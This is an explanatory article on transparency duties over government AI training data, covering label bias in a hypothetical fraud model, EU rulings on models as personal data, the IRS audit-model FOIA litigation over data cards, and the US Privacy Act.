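# Transparency duties over the training data of government AI

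## What training data is and which laws reach it

Transparency duties over the training data of government AI legally require public agencies to disclose or justify the records they use to build AI models. Training data are the records that an agency or its contractor uses to set a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Agencies hold many such records, including tax returns, benefit claims, hospital files and border photographs, because people have little choice about handing them over. An agency may have used a person's benefit claim, without their knowledge, to build a model that selects other claimants for investigation.

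US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, as Caputo reports in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). They marked 445 as "high-impact", the federal term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. The total does not show how many of these uses involve models that agencies trained on their own records. Many of the laws that might require agencies to disclose this are older than the technology, and legislators wrote them with files and databases in mind.

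### A benefits office and 10,000 case files

Suppose a benefits office trains a model on 10,000 closed case files to score new claims for fraud risk.

The data was collected years ago, when claimants gave their income, household and address to get paid, and caseworkers added notes. The office then selects 5,000 files from its North district and 5,000 from its South, leaving out anything that is incomplete or exists only on paper. *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance for the EU's own institutions, lists such gaps among the main sources of bias, along with patterns already present in the data and the wrong choice of variables.

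Each file then needs a label, the answer that the model should learn to give. The office labels a file "fraud" if an investigator closed the case that way and "no fraud" otherwise. Suppose a tenth of the claims in each district were fraudulent, 500 in the North and 500 in the South. Investigators opened 40% of the North files and 10% of the South files, chosen at random, and caught every fraudulent claim they looked at. The labels now show 200 frauds in the North and 50 in the South. The other 750 fraudulent claims are labelled "no fraud" because nobody opened those files. Past officials' choices enter the model through these labels, which depend on where investigators looked as much as on what claimants did. The labels also depend on how each investigator used the word "fraud", since one may close as fraud a case that a colleague would attribute to a misread form.

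For training, the office sets aside 2,000 files and fits the model to the remaining 8,000. A simple model gives every field $x_i$ in the file a weight $w_i$, adds them up and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)}}$$

The computer adjusts $b$ and the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. In this set, 160 of the 4,000 North files and 40 of the 4,000 South files carry the fraud label. If the districts are otherwise alike, the best fit gives a North claim a risk of 4% and a South claim 1%.

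Testing will not reveal the problem, because it measures how well the model agrees with past investigators. The 2,000 files set aside for testing contain 40 labelled frauds from the North and 10 from the South, as the model predicts, but the true fraud rate is 10% in both places. The public would learn even less from an accuracy figure alone, since a model that marked every file "no fraud" would match 97.5% of the test labels.

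Once the model is in use, it scores new claims and nobody opens the old files again. If the office sends its investigators to the claims with the highest scores, they will look mainly in the North. They will find fraud there, as they would anywhere they looked, and supply next year's model with more of the same labels.

### Training, fine-tuning and records supplied at the moment of use

The office could also buy a finished language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, perhaps old decision letters. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the letters are training data too. Developers often also have people rate the model's answers, to bring it into line, as the EDPS puts it, with the developers' own values. Like the investigators' outcomes, those ratings turn somebody's judgement into the answer the model should give.

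An office can also supply records to a finished model when it needs an answer, without changing the model's parameters. A caseworker can paste a file into the prompt, or software can find relevant passages in an internal document store and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If a file is deleted from the store, later answers can no longer draw on it, whereas deleting a file after a model has trained on it leaves the parameters unchanged. Prompts can still become training data, because some systems collect what users type and train on it later.

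Outsiders struggle to tell which of these an agency is doing. Consult, a British government tool that sorts responses to public consultations, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's May 2026 article *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. In it, the campaign group complains that the public knows little about how government models, whether agencies built or bought them, store and process people's data.

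### Why a model is harder to correct than a database

A clerk can find a claimant's row in a database, read it and change it, and every later search returns the new entry. The fraud model contains no individual rows that a clerk could look up or correct. Suppose a North claimant proves that the "fraud" on file was an honest mistake, and the office corrects the file. If it also retrains the model, the North will have 159 labelled frauds in 4,000 training files instead of 160, and the risk score for a North claim will fall from 4% to 3.975%.

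Some institutions fear that corrections will spoil their models. The EDPS reassures them that changing one entry in a massive training set is unlikely to matter. For the same reason, the correction is unlikely to help the claimant.

Finding a person's data in a training set can be hard. The EDPS tells institutions to work out whether a request concerns training data, fine-tuning and other post-training data, prompts or outputs, and considers requests about the training stages the difficult ones. Developers merge data from many sources and transform it before training, so a browsing history, for instance, becomes a profile of favourite site categories. An institution that can show that it cannot identify the person need not grant access, correction or erasure, unless the person supplies details that make identification possible. If an institution corrects a record, it must alter a model built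 on that record only if the model itself contains the data or allows someone to infer it, in which case it may have to retrain the model.

In one of the EDPS's hypothetical cases, a staff chatbot gives a false employment history for a named employee. When the employee asks for a correction, the institution searches its data, finds no source for the error and says it cannot correct it. The employee then sends the full transcript, including the prompts, and the institution accepts the request and gives the model a standing instruction not to repeat the falsehood. The employee has done most of the investigating, and the instruction acts on the model's output without changing whatever in its parameters produced the error.

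### When a model is itself personal data

European law gives people rights over personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether a trained model can count as personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that it sometimes can, because information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a mathematical form from which someone could extract it.

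A model designed to provide information about the people in its training data always counts as personal data. The Board's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about those people directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all means reasonably likely to be used, including by outsiders not meant to have access. Regulators may accept lighter testing for a model that only employees can access than for a public one. An agency that claims its model is anonymous must document the basis for that claim.

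*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, lists warning signs that a model has memorised records: unusual individuals in the data, duplicates, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and fine-tuning on personal data. In one example, a model predicts lung cancer from air pollution, and a few patients come from areas with little data. An attacker might use the model's scores to work out whether those patients have cancer, and CNIL considers their presence in the data enough on its own to require a simulated attack. CNIL also says that the absence of all these signs does not prove that a model is free of memorised records.

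The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which appeared in July 2026, set out a sharper test. It compares the output produced from the original dataset $D$ with the output produced from $D'$, a copy without one person's records. If an inference about that person works equally well from both outputs, it came from knowledge of the population and not from the person's own data. Removing one ordinary North claimant barely changes the 4% score, so the score does not turn the model into that claimant's personal data. But if the files include only one household of eleven, and a more elaborate model rates such a household at 90% when trained with its file and 3% without it, that model has retained information about the family.

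The EDPB's draft guidelines list AI models among the aggregates that can still identify individuals. They also make anonymity depend on who holds the data, except that a contractor acting on an agency's behalf must treat the data as personal if the agency can identify the people in it. An agency therefore cannot escape its duties by removing names before sending files to its supplier. The Board invited comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

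If the model holds personal data, whoever runs it must inform people and let them exercise their rights over that data. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* reports that CNIL still had guidance on how the law applies to such models on its agenda for 2026. If the training was unlawful, regulators can order the erasure of the dataset or, where proportionate, the model. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, does not apply to its operation, and that unlawful training should not affect its later use. Regulators can still penalise the training itself, and new claimants keep their rights over the data the office enters about them. These rules do not correct the skewed labels, so even an anonymous fraud model could still send investigators to the wrong district.

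### Three families of law

Records laws let any person ask an agency for documents, whether or not the documents concern them. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) dates from 1966, and Congress extended it to electronic records in 1996, according to the National Archives' *Statutory Reform Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026). In *Freedom of Information Laws and Access to Government Data in the Age of AI*, Karr considers such laws flawed but sees them as what the public has while AI regulation is young. People already use them to request records about AI training. In June 2025, two days after the US Food and Drug Administration launched an AI assistant called Elsa, a lawyer requested all records on its "development, training and use", as Law Street Media's *FOIAengine* reports.

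Records laws can cover the data itself as well as the paperwork about it. The American Civil Liberties Union asked the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, for spreadsheet data on five stages of enforcement and deportation. ICE released 21 spreadsheets but refused to replace the exempt personal identification numbers with meaningless codes, according to Justia's summary of *ACLU Immigrants' Rts. Project v. ICE* (2023). Without such codes, nobody can link one person's rows across the tables. A federal appeals court sided with the ACLU, reasoning that the swap "does not alter the content of any record", as quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case. Training sets are often rows about people too, so the ruling should help anyone who wants to study one without learning who is in it. The ruling does not require an agency to write an explanation that doesn't already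 exist, and a requester who wins gets documents but no change to the model.

Privacy laws such as the GDPR and the US Privacy Act of 1974 impose duties towards the people the data describe, but they cover government unevenly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that Singapore's general data protection act does not apply to public agencies, and that a separate statute governs their data sharing. Where privacy laws do apply, they cover data from collection through training and use, and the EDPS expects EU institutions to find separate legal grounds for developing a model and for deploying it. But the laws' strongest protection applies only after training. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a huge dataset scraped from the web, concludes that training alone does not trigger the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, and that the GDPR gives people a general right to object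 but no explicit right to opt out of training.

Administrative-procedure laws govern how officials use power. They require agencies to give reasons, to publish certain rules in draft for comment, and to defend the result in court. These duties attach to decisions and rules. Fitting a model looks like neither, even though the model's weights determine who gets investigated. Caputo proposes closing this gap with a dossier on each model's purpose, testing and versions, and with new procedure whenever an update in effect amends the rule the model applies. Both measures would take time. The benefits office could refit all its weights in an afternoon, whereas by Caputo's account, the recent revision of one US air-quality limit took three years and 700,000 comments to change a single number.

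| Stage | Records laws | Privacy laws | Administrative-procedure laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection and selection | Forms, data-sharing agreements, selection criteria | Notice to the people described, limits on reuse | Only where a rule governs what the agency collects |
| Labelling | Manuals and outcome codes | Accuracy of each person's record | The original decision behind a label, if still open to appeal |
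| Training and testing | Test reports, dataset descriptions, sometimes rows without identities | Legal ground, objection, the model as possible personal data | Publication and comment, if the model amounts to a rule |
| Use | Contracts, instructions to staff | Rights over inputs and outputs, limits on automated decisions | Reasons, appeal, court review |

### Five rungs of contestation

Contestation is the power to challenge a record, a use of data, a decision or a rule, and to get an answer that can change it. It has five levels, and the example of the benefits office shows what each could achieve.

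1. Learning of the use. A past claimant finds out that the office trained a fraud model on files like theirs. Most other challenges depend on this one.
2. Correcting a record. The claimant with the misread form gets "fraud" removed. That may matter a great deal the next time a caseworker opens the file, and hardly at all to the model.
3. Objecting to the use. The claimant asks the office to keep the file out of training. Timing decides much here, because afterwards only retraining can undo the file's effect. For developers who rely on their own legitimate interests, the EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable interval between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people can act in time, or offering an unconditional opt-out.
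4. Challenging a decision. A new claimant whose benefit the office stopped after a high score demands reasons and appeals. This person may never have been in the training data. Winning repairs one case.
5. Challenging the rule or design. Somebody attacks the labels, the use of district as a field, the score that triggers an investigation or, in a language model, the values that the raters rewarded. Only here can anyone make the office deal with the fact that its investigators opened four North files for every one in the South.

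## The US tax agency's audit models and the lawsuit over their data

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, can audit only a small share of returns, so it scores them and audits those that look most likely to be wrong. It trains its scoring models on earlier returns and the results of auditing some of them. One long-standing model, the Discriminant Function (DIF), rates each return by how likely an audit is to change the tax due. More recently, according to Tax Notes' *Transparency, Oversight Urged for IRS Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the agency announced that it was using AI to choose large partnerships for audit and piloting it on people who claim the earned income tax credit (EITC), a credit for low-paid workers.

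### What past audits teach a model

The benefits office marked its unopened files "no fraud", whereas tax returns that nobody audited have no label, so a model fitted only to audit results is not trained on them. How much this omission matters depends on how the IRS chose which returns to audit.

Take 10,000 partnership returns, of which 1,000 report a large loss. Suppose the IRS audits 200 of those and 90 of the other 9,000, and finds unpaid tax in 100 of the first group (50%) and 9 of the second (10%). A model fitted to these audits has 109 examples of noncompliance, and all but nine come from partnerships with large losses. But each audited loss-making return stands for five returns in the population, and each of the others stands for 100. If the IRS picked at random within each group, the estimated number of noncompliant returns is

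$$100 \times 5 + 9 \times 100 = 1{,}400$$

and 900 of them are in the group about which the model has learned least. The weighting works only because of the random picks. If examiners chose the 90 because something about them looked odd, 10% is probably too high, and nobody can tell from the audit file by how much.

In July 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the IRS had built its partnership audit models without representative samples and on untested assumptions, according to Tax Notes. GAO recommended using a representative sample, testing the main assumptions, and creating a formal process for improving the models with new audit results, and the IRS agreed. In May 2025 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's own watchdog, concluded that the agency could still make more use of audit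 results in its selection models and needed better ways to evaluate the models' performance.

IRS officials told GAO that a smaller enforcement staff would carry out fewer audits and so produce less training data, according to FedScoop. One official said the agency might shelve a model trained to flag returns, because nobody would be left to audit them.

Data that the IRS takes from elsewhere can cause a different kind of error in a model. Congress had allowed the agency to reject some EITC claims automatically when a federal registry of child support orders showed the child in somebody else's custody. According to a 2015 report by Nina Olson, then the national taxpayer advocate, only about 39% of the returns selected through such mismatches were correctly selected. The IRS agreed to stop using the registry this way. Anyone who knew the IRS was using the registry could have asked whether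 it was fit for the purpose, but the agency has disclosed little information of that sort about its audit models.

### From training data to data cards

Tax Analysts, the nonprofit that publishes *Tax Notes*, asked for the training and testing data behind the algorithms that select returns in several IRS enforcement campaigns. These included campaigns on inflated costs of goods sold, on partners who deduct losses larger than their stake in the partnership, and on high earners who file no return. The IRS refused under FOIA's exemption 7(E), which covers law-enforcement techniques. Tax Analysts appealed and asked for redacted documents instead. The IRS Independent Office of Appeals decided that the agency had used the right exemption.

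In June 2024 Reza Rashidi, of the IRS research division, told *Tax Notes* that the agency had not thought about providing data cards, which describe a dataset and which the publication likens to the facts label on a drug. He said the IRS might be able to release some nonsensitive material explaining what data it used and how. The agency then declined to comment further or to make Rashidi available again.

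Tax Analysts sued the IRS in the federal district court in Washington on 8 May 2025, according to the docket on PacerMonitor (2025). By the time Judge Cooper ruled on 14 October 2026, the disputed records were the data cards of the agency's AI models. The IRS had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that Exemption 7(E) protected much of the information on the cards. The judge granted the motion in part and denied it in part, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*.

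So the ruling concerns descriptions of the data and does not bring the public closer to seeing the returns and audit results themselves. An agency that partly loses does not always have to publish at once, since judges often let it submit a better explanation. In March 2026, for example, another judge in the same court let the National Cancer Institute file more evidence for withholdings it had not yet justified, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). Still, the IRS did not win completely on 7(E), and a data card is much easier than a model to separate into secret and harmless parts.

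### What counts as a law-enforcement technique

Exemption 7(E) applies only to records that an agency compiled for law enforcement. It protects techniques and procedures for investigations or prosecutions, and guidelines for them, if disclosure could reasonably be expected to help people get around the law.

Judges in Washington require fairly little proof of that danger. In a March 2026 case about prisoner transport, the government was allowed to withhold several categories of information by showing "logically how release of the requested information might create a risk of circumvention". The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota, requires an actual expectation of harm. A Washington judge declined to adopt this stricter standard in *Leopold v. CIA*, also in March 2026. FOIA lets people sue where they live as well as in Washington, so the IRS could find it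 harder to withhold the same record from someone who sues in Minneapolis.

Even in Washington, an agency has to say what the technique is. In *Schiff v. IRS*, also decided in March 2026, the judge found that the IRS had described its reasons only in general terms and had never specified which technique or procedure was at stake. Two months earlier, a court in Alabama had let the IRS withhold its guidance to examiners on claims for the employee retention credit, a pandemic tax credit. That court relied on 7(E) and on exemption 7(A), which protects pending enforcement proceedings, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. District Court Upholds IRS Use of FOIA Exemptions to Protect Guidance* (2026).

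*Court Opinions (2026)* (Blutstein and Mulvey, 2026) summarises two other rulings from early 2026, which concern information closer to what a data card contains. In *Judicial Watch v. DOJ*, the FBI could withhold the quarterly totals it paid Twitter for answering legal requests, because the totals would reveal how often it used the technique and which platforms it favoured. In *Foster v. DEA*, the government had to release security-camera footage of a clinic's parking lot. The footage was more than fifteen years old and came from a camera that did not belong to the agency, so it could not show how the agency selects targets or conducts surveillance.

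By that reasoning, the IRS would struggle to keep secret the mere fact that it trained a model on returns from, say, 2014 to 2018. It would have a better argument for withholding a table of how many audits of each kind went into the training set, because those counts, like the payments to Twitter, show where an agency has focused its attention.

### The tax code's own protection for audit data

The IRS has stronger grounds for withholding the training data itself under exemption 3, which covers information that another statute keeps secret. Section 6103 of the tax code contains two such provisions.

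The broader section makes tax returns and "return information" confidential. *U.S. Court of Appeals Upholds IRS Denial of FOIA Request* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the federal appeals court in New York held that the section qualifies under exemption 3 and upheld the IRS's refusal to give a requester other people's returns. The Supreme Court decided in 1987, in *Church of Scientology v. IRS*, that return information stays confidential even after the agency deletes the details that identify a taxpayer. The section also restricts what the IRS may give other agencies. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld an injunction against the IRS's policy of sharing taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities, according to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026).

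Congress added the narrower rule to section 6103(b)(2) in 1981, with audit selection in mind. If the Treasury secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement of the tax laws, no other law can force the IRS to disclose the standards it uses to select returns for examination, or "data used or to be used for determining such standards". The Department of Justice's *Grand Marina Invs. v. IRS* (2025) summarises a dispute involving DIF scores in which the IRS invoked the rule.

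The clause describes the training set for an audit model very well, though its drafters were thinking of DIF. It fits data cards less well. A card describes the data and is not itself used to determine anything, so a requester can argue that the clause does not cover it. The IRS could answer that a sufficiently detailed description reveals the data or the standard. That answer seems weak for a card that lists only source files and tax years, and much stronger for one that lists every variable with its range.

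### Companies' secrets and people's privacy

Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside, so the IRS cannot use it for what its own staff wrote about its own data. It matters when a contractor supplies the model. Whether it applies depends on how the company that supplied the information treats it. According to FOIA Advisor, a judge in a March 2026 case about crash reports for cars with driver-assistance systems let the road-safety regulator withhold Tesla's software versions and crash narratives, but found that it had improperly redacted information from other manufacturers. To withhold a supplier's account of its training data, an agency therefore needs evidence about that supplier and must also show that disclosure would foreseeably cause harm.

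Exemption 6 protects personal privacy, and judges weigh the intrusion against the public's interest in knowing what the government is doing. In the same case, the judge considered the privacy interest in crash locations slight because the spreadsheet did not identify anyone by itself. The judge wanted more information, however, before weighing that interest against the public's.

An agency also cannot always withhold a dataset because of its size. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held about 7.8 million free-text responses from a vaccine-safety survey, some of which contained names, birthdates and social security numbers. The CDC said it lacked the staff to review them by hand, but in January 2024 a Texas court ordered it to redact the personal details and release the rest, according to *Case Law Developments* (2025) from ASAP, a professional society for people who handle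 records requests. Courts may order the same for other agencies' training sets, but mostly not for tax data, because section 6103 involves no balancing of privacy against disclosure.

### When a query creates a new record

FOIA gives people access to existing records but does not oblige an agency to create new ones. This distinction is easy to apply to paper files but harder to apply to databases, because almost any answer requires someone to run a query and produce a new table.

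In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. DOJ* that using a query to extract a subset of existing data does not create a new record. The ACLU's case against ICE extends the idea to a small change in the data, replacing identification numbers with codes.

*Long v. ICE*, decided in March 2026, shows the limits of requests for data dictionaries, which list a database's fields and explain its codes. The judge accepted that ICE could not simply query the databases for them and could instead search a separate repository of technical documents, even if the result was imperfect. But the judge also accepted objections that ICE had left things out, including plain-English translations of codes, and neither side won outright.

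A requester could ask the IRS for every 2018 partnership return in a training set, with codes in place of taxpayer numbers, and have a good answer to the objection that this would require creating a new record. The request would still fail under section 6103. The IRS would have less legal reason to withhold a data card, but a request for one could succeed only if someone at the agency had already written it.

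### Would disclosure help evaders?

Robert Kovacev, a former Justice Department tax lawyer, told *Tax Notes* that if the IRS disclosed its methods, "people would just plan around whatever the algorithm happens to be". James McTigue of the Government Accountability Office worried about showing people how to avoid complying. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, has also accepted that the risk of gaming can justify disclosing less about enforcement systems.

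An evader needs quite specific information, however. Suppose a model flags returns that score 70 or more, and a return scores 75 because of a false $40,000 deduction. Each $1,000 of the deduction adds one point. Someone who knows the weight and the threshold can get down to 69 by claiming $34,000, which means giving up part of the gain, or by moving $6,000 to a line that the model ignores, which costs nothing. In general, to bring a score $s$ below a threshold $t$ by changing one field with weight $w$, the evader must reduce that field by more than

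$$\frac{s-t}{w}$$

A data card that names the source files and tax years does not reveal the model's weights or threshold. But anyone with the complete training data, including the audit results, could fit a similar model and estimate the weights. The threshold would be harder to guess, since it depends partly on how many examiners the IRS has. The argument about evasion is therefore much stronger against Tax Analysts' original request than against a request for data cards.

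The entry on known limits is the difficult part of a card. If the IRS writes there that the training set contains few partnerships below a certain size, critics learn that the model may perform badly on small partnerships, and the owners of those partnerships learn that it may miss them. The IRS could reasonably withhold the exact size and still disclose that the sample was unrepresentative, which GAO had already made public.

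Pete Sepp of the National Taxpayers Union, a taxpayers' advocacy group, thinks releasing information about the data might even help compliance. Olson says Europeans have the same fear of reverse engineering but continue the discussion anyway. Olson sits on the board of the plaintiff, Tax Analysts, which publishes *Tax Notes*, so neither Olson nor *Tax Notes* is neutral. But nobody quoted in the *Tax Notes* article, on either side, points to a case where describing training data helped someone evade tax.

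Some proposals would avoid publication altogether. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that the IRS hire independent auditors to check its systems. The auditors could see the weights and limits without telling anyone else, but the public would have to trust the auditors.

### The records that the IRS keeps about its models

In May 2024 the IRS issued interim guidance, *AI Governance and Principles*, with sections on releasing code, models and data. Tax Notes reports that it directed the agency to publish code and models in active use, but with broad exceptions, and left the decisions to Treasury and IRS officials. In March 2025 the *Interim Policy for AI Governance* replaced it. In February 2026 the IRS added its AI policy to its permanent staff manual, which requires an entry for every model and dataset once deployed. An entry doesn't make the model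 or dataset public, but it gives requesters something specific to ask for.

The agency's existing inventory of AI uses, which it compiles under the government-wide rules, had gaps. It contained 126 active uses as of June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit published in March. More than half of them, 65, were either too sensitive for public reporting or were research that the rules exempt. GAO published details of 57 others in a supplement. GAO found that some entries lacked required information. It also found that the inventory left out several AI tools that IRS officials said the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases, so a member of the public could not have known to ask about them.

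Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that by September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some. TIGTA examined how the agency had checked the data in five cases, according to Bracken (2026) in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. One had documented testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation. Managers said that staff had done the checks and acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not prioritised writing the procedures down. Five cases are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole agency. For the four without documentation, a FOIA request could not have produced any testing records, however a judge ruled on Exemption 7(E). The IRS accepted the recommendation to standardise and document its checks,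 and said it had already acted on it.

Researchers met the same obstacle in local government years earlier. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 records requests to agencies in 23 states about six predictive programs. Almost none of the agencies provided enough information to judge the policy choices in the algorithms. Companies' trade secrecy claims were partly responsible, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that a bigger problem was that governments had often never generated or obtained the relevant records.

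### Delays and refusals

In *Obligations under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, Walker (2026) reminded IRS staff in April that agencies have 20 business days to respond to a request. Tax Analysts waited 17 months after filing its suit for the ruling on the data cards.

The IRS has upheld its own refusals of FOIA requests in an average of 93% of appeals since 2008, and its average response time has doubled, according to Bloomberg Tax's *FOIA Failures at the IRS Are Leaving Taxpayers in the Dark*. The article is a critic's commentary, and the 93% could mean that most of the refusals were correct. Allan Blutstein, a former government FOIA lawyer, says in Loricchio's *Inside the IRS's Relationship With Palantir Technologies* that few people appeal and even fewer sue, and that he can see how that might tempt offices to favour speed over accuracy.

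Staff cuts have worsened delays at other agencies. The CDC closed its FOIA office under a workforce reduction order and sent all requests to another part of the health department. According to FOIA Advisor, a judge let a lawsuit over the resulting delays proceed in March 2026 and doubted the government's claim of exceptional circumstances, because the government had caused the delays itself. Large court orders can also make other requesters wait longer. A Texas court required the Food and Drug Administration to release up to 180,000 pages a month, and in February 2026 a judge in Washington paused a different case against the agency for 18 months as a result, according to Blutstein and Mulvey.

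Suing sometimes makes an agency respond faster to records requests. The Interior Department had produced no documents for any of one requester's nine requests before the requester sued, then sped up abruptly. The judge ordered the department to pay the legal fees.

### What a taxpayer can contest

A taxpayer who disagrees with the result of an audit can challenge the tax, but challenging the selection is harder because the IRS need not tell people that AI picked their return. Kovacev sometimes suspects that AI picked a client's return but has no way to know, and thinks the agency could say so without revealing much. Holly Paz, who led the IRS's large-business division, told tax professionals in 2024 that "a tax technical person" takes part at every stage of selecting large partnerships. Paz did not say whether that person worked for the IRS or for a contractor.

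Olson wants the IRS to put its systems and their data through public notice and comment, so that people can object to data they think is wrong before an audit. The data cards could make these comments better informed, but a FOIA ruling does not entitle anyone to a response.

The objection that changed IRS practice came from researchers who had seen the data. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and their colleagues used tax and audit records to show that Black taxpayers were about three to five times as likely to be audited as others. They traced much of the gap to the algorithms that select earned income tax credit (EITC) claims for audit. Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, responded that the agency would carry out fewer EITC audits than usual and was testing new tools to reduce the disparity.

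## The US Privacy Act when personal records are reused to train a model

The Privacy Act of 1974 sets rules for how US federal agencies collect, use and share records about people. Unlike FOIA, which anyone can use, it gives rights to the people the records describe, who can see their own files and ask for corrections. Congress passed it after the Watergate scandal and the exposure of COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert campaign against domestic political groups. By then, federal data banks held more than 1.25 billion records on American residents, according to Stuessy's *The Privacy Act of 1974* (2023).

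The Privacy Act's drafters did not have machine learning in mind, so whether the Act limits training depends on how its existing terms apply to that use. Suppose the benefits office with the 10,000 closed case files is a federal agency that wants to train its fraud model on them.

### Which records the Act covers

Most of the Act's duties apply to a system of records, meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or other identifier. The case files qualify, because caseworkers look claimants up by name or Social Security number. The training set may not qualify, because once the office has copied the files into a table and replaced the names with codes, its programmers load all 10,000 rows together and never need to look anybody up. According to *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, a 2026 plan for rewriting the Act from the office of Representative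 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, courts go by how an agency actually retrieves its records, so the ability to search by name is not enough.

This gap appeared soon after the Act passed. In 1977 a commission that Congress had created to study the law described how the Veterans Administration searched its records by psychiatric diagnosis, age and other attributes to produce lists of names for another agency. Such a search returns identified people even though nobody entered an identifier. Language models widen the gap because an official can ask one in ordinary English for claimants who moved house twice in a year.

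The fraud model, a set of weights, almost certainly falls outside the Act. A record must contain a name or another identifier, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, also requires it to be "about" the person. The weight for living in the North is not about any one claimant. The Act also has no equivalent to the European test of whether someone could extract a person's data from a model. But if the office stores a new claimant's risk score in that person's file, the score becomes part of a record that the claimant can ask to see, unless the office has claimed one of the Act's exemptions for investigatory material.

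The Privacy Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, although the Judicial Redress Act of 2015 gives citizens of certain other countries some rights to sue. If 600 of the 10,000 claimants had temporary visas, most of those 600 could not invoke the Privacy Act, even though the model would be trained on their files too.

To build the training set, however, the office must take records out of the case files, and the Act does restrict that.

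### What the public notice has to contain

An agency must publish a system of records notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, for each system of records it keeps. The notice lists the kinds of people and records in the system, where the information comes from, the "routine uses" for which the agency may disclose it, how long the agency keeps the records and how people can see and contest their own. Stuessy explains that an agency must also send a proposal to Congress and to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, when it sets up a system or significantly changes one.

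Nothing on that list specifically concerns training. "Routine use" means disclosure to outsiders, so an office that trains a model with its own staff could argue that its old notice already covers the work. A simple search of the *Federal Register* finds no notices that name AI training as a use, although some may use other wording.

In April 2026, the US Department of Agriculture proposed "to modify 12 systems of records to include a new routine use" that would let it send records to the Treasury (USDA, 2026). President Trump had ordered agencies in 2025 to add such a use so that the Treasury could look for fraud and improper payments. OMB supplied standard wording, which covers any disclosure "relevant to review payment and award eligibility" through a Treasury checking system. A farmer who found the notice would learn who may receive the records and roughly why, but not whether the Treasury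 may train a model on them.

Notices can be more specific. The notice for the National Accuracy Clearinghouse (NAC), which checks whether anyone is receiving food aid from two states at once, explains that states convert names, birth dates and Social Security numbers into code before sharing them, and that "these identifiers are not uploaded directly to the NAC." An agency could describe a training run in about as many words, giving the years of the files, the fields it kept and the company that held the data.

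Other notices are so broad that they might cover almost anything. The transportation department runs a system in which consumers report unsafe trucking companies, and its notice allows disclosure to foreign governments for counter-terrorism. The Association of Public Data Users calls reading such documents "a technical exercise that is unfamiliar to most people" and offers a two-page checklist in its *How to Review a Privacy Act System of Records Notice* (2026). Congresswoman Trahan's office complains that agencies often need months, if not years, to update a notice, which gives them a reason to write vaguely the first time.

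### Access by staff and contractors

An agency may not disclose a record about a person from a system of records to anyone without that person's written consent, subject to about a dozen exceptions. One exception lets the agency's own employees see records if they "have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". An employee hired by the benefits office to build a fraud model would probably qualify, because detecting fraud is part of the office's work. A claimant could object that the employee needs incomes and outcomes but not names, which is a good argument for removing the names but not for stopping the training.

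Agencies must keep an account of most disclosures for at least five years and show it to the person on request, but this duty does not cover need-to-know access by their own staff. A claimant who asked where their file had gone might therefore not learn that the office had copied it into a training set, even though they could learn that the office had sent it to the Treasury.

Outside engineers are a harder case because they are not the agency's employees. *Using AI to Improve the Government* (2025), by the legal scholar Frazier, argues that entering personal records into an AI company's system is probably a disclosure, since courts treat granting access as one. Frazier considers the question closer if the model runs on the government's own computers. The argument concerned officials feeding Education Department records into an AI system, apparently for analysis, but it applies at least as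 well to fine-tuning, because a supplier that fine-tunes its model on decision letters has to hold the letters while it does so.

The benefits office would therefore want a routine use that covers contractors. The notice must list that use, which must be "compatible" with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The D.C. Circuit has read "compatible" to mean that the disclosure "would not actually frustrate the purposes for which the information was gathered." Paying a contractor to build a fraud model from benefit claims easily passes that test. Giving the files to a company that wanted to improve a commercial product would be harder to defend, but even that might not frustrate the payment of benefits.

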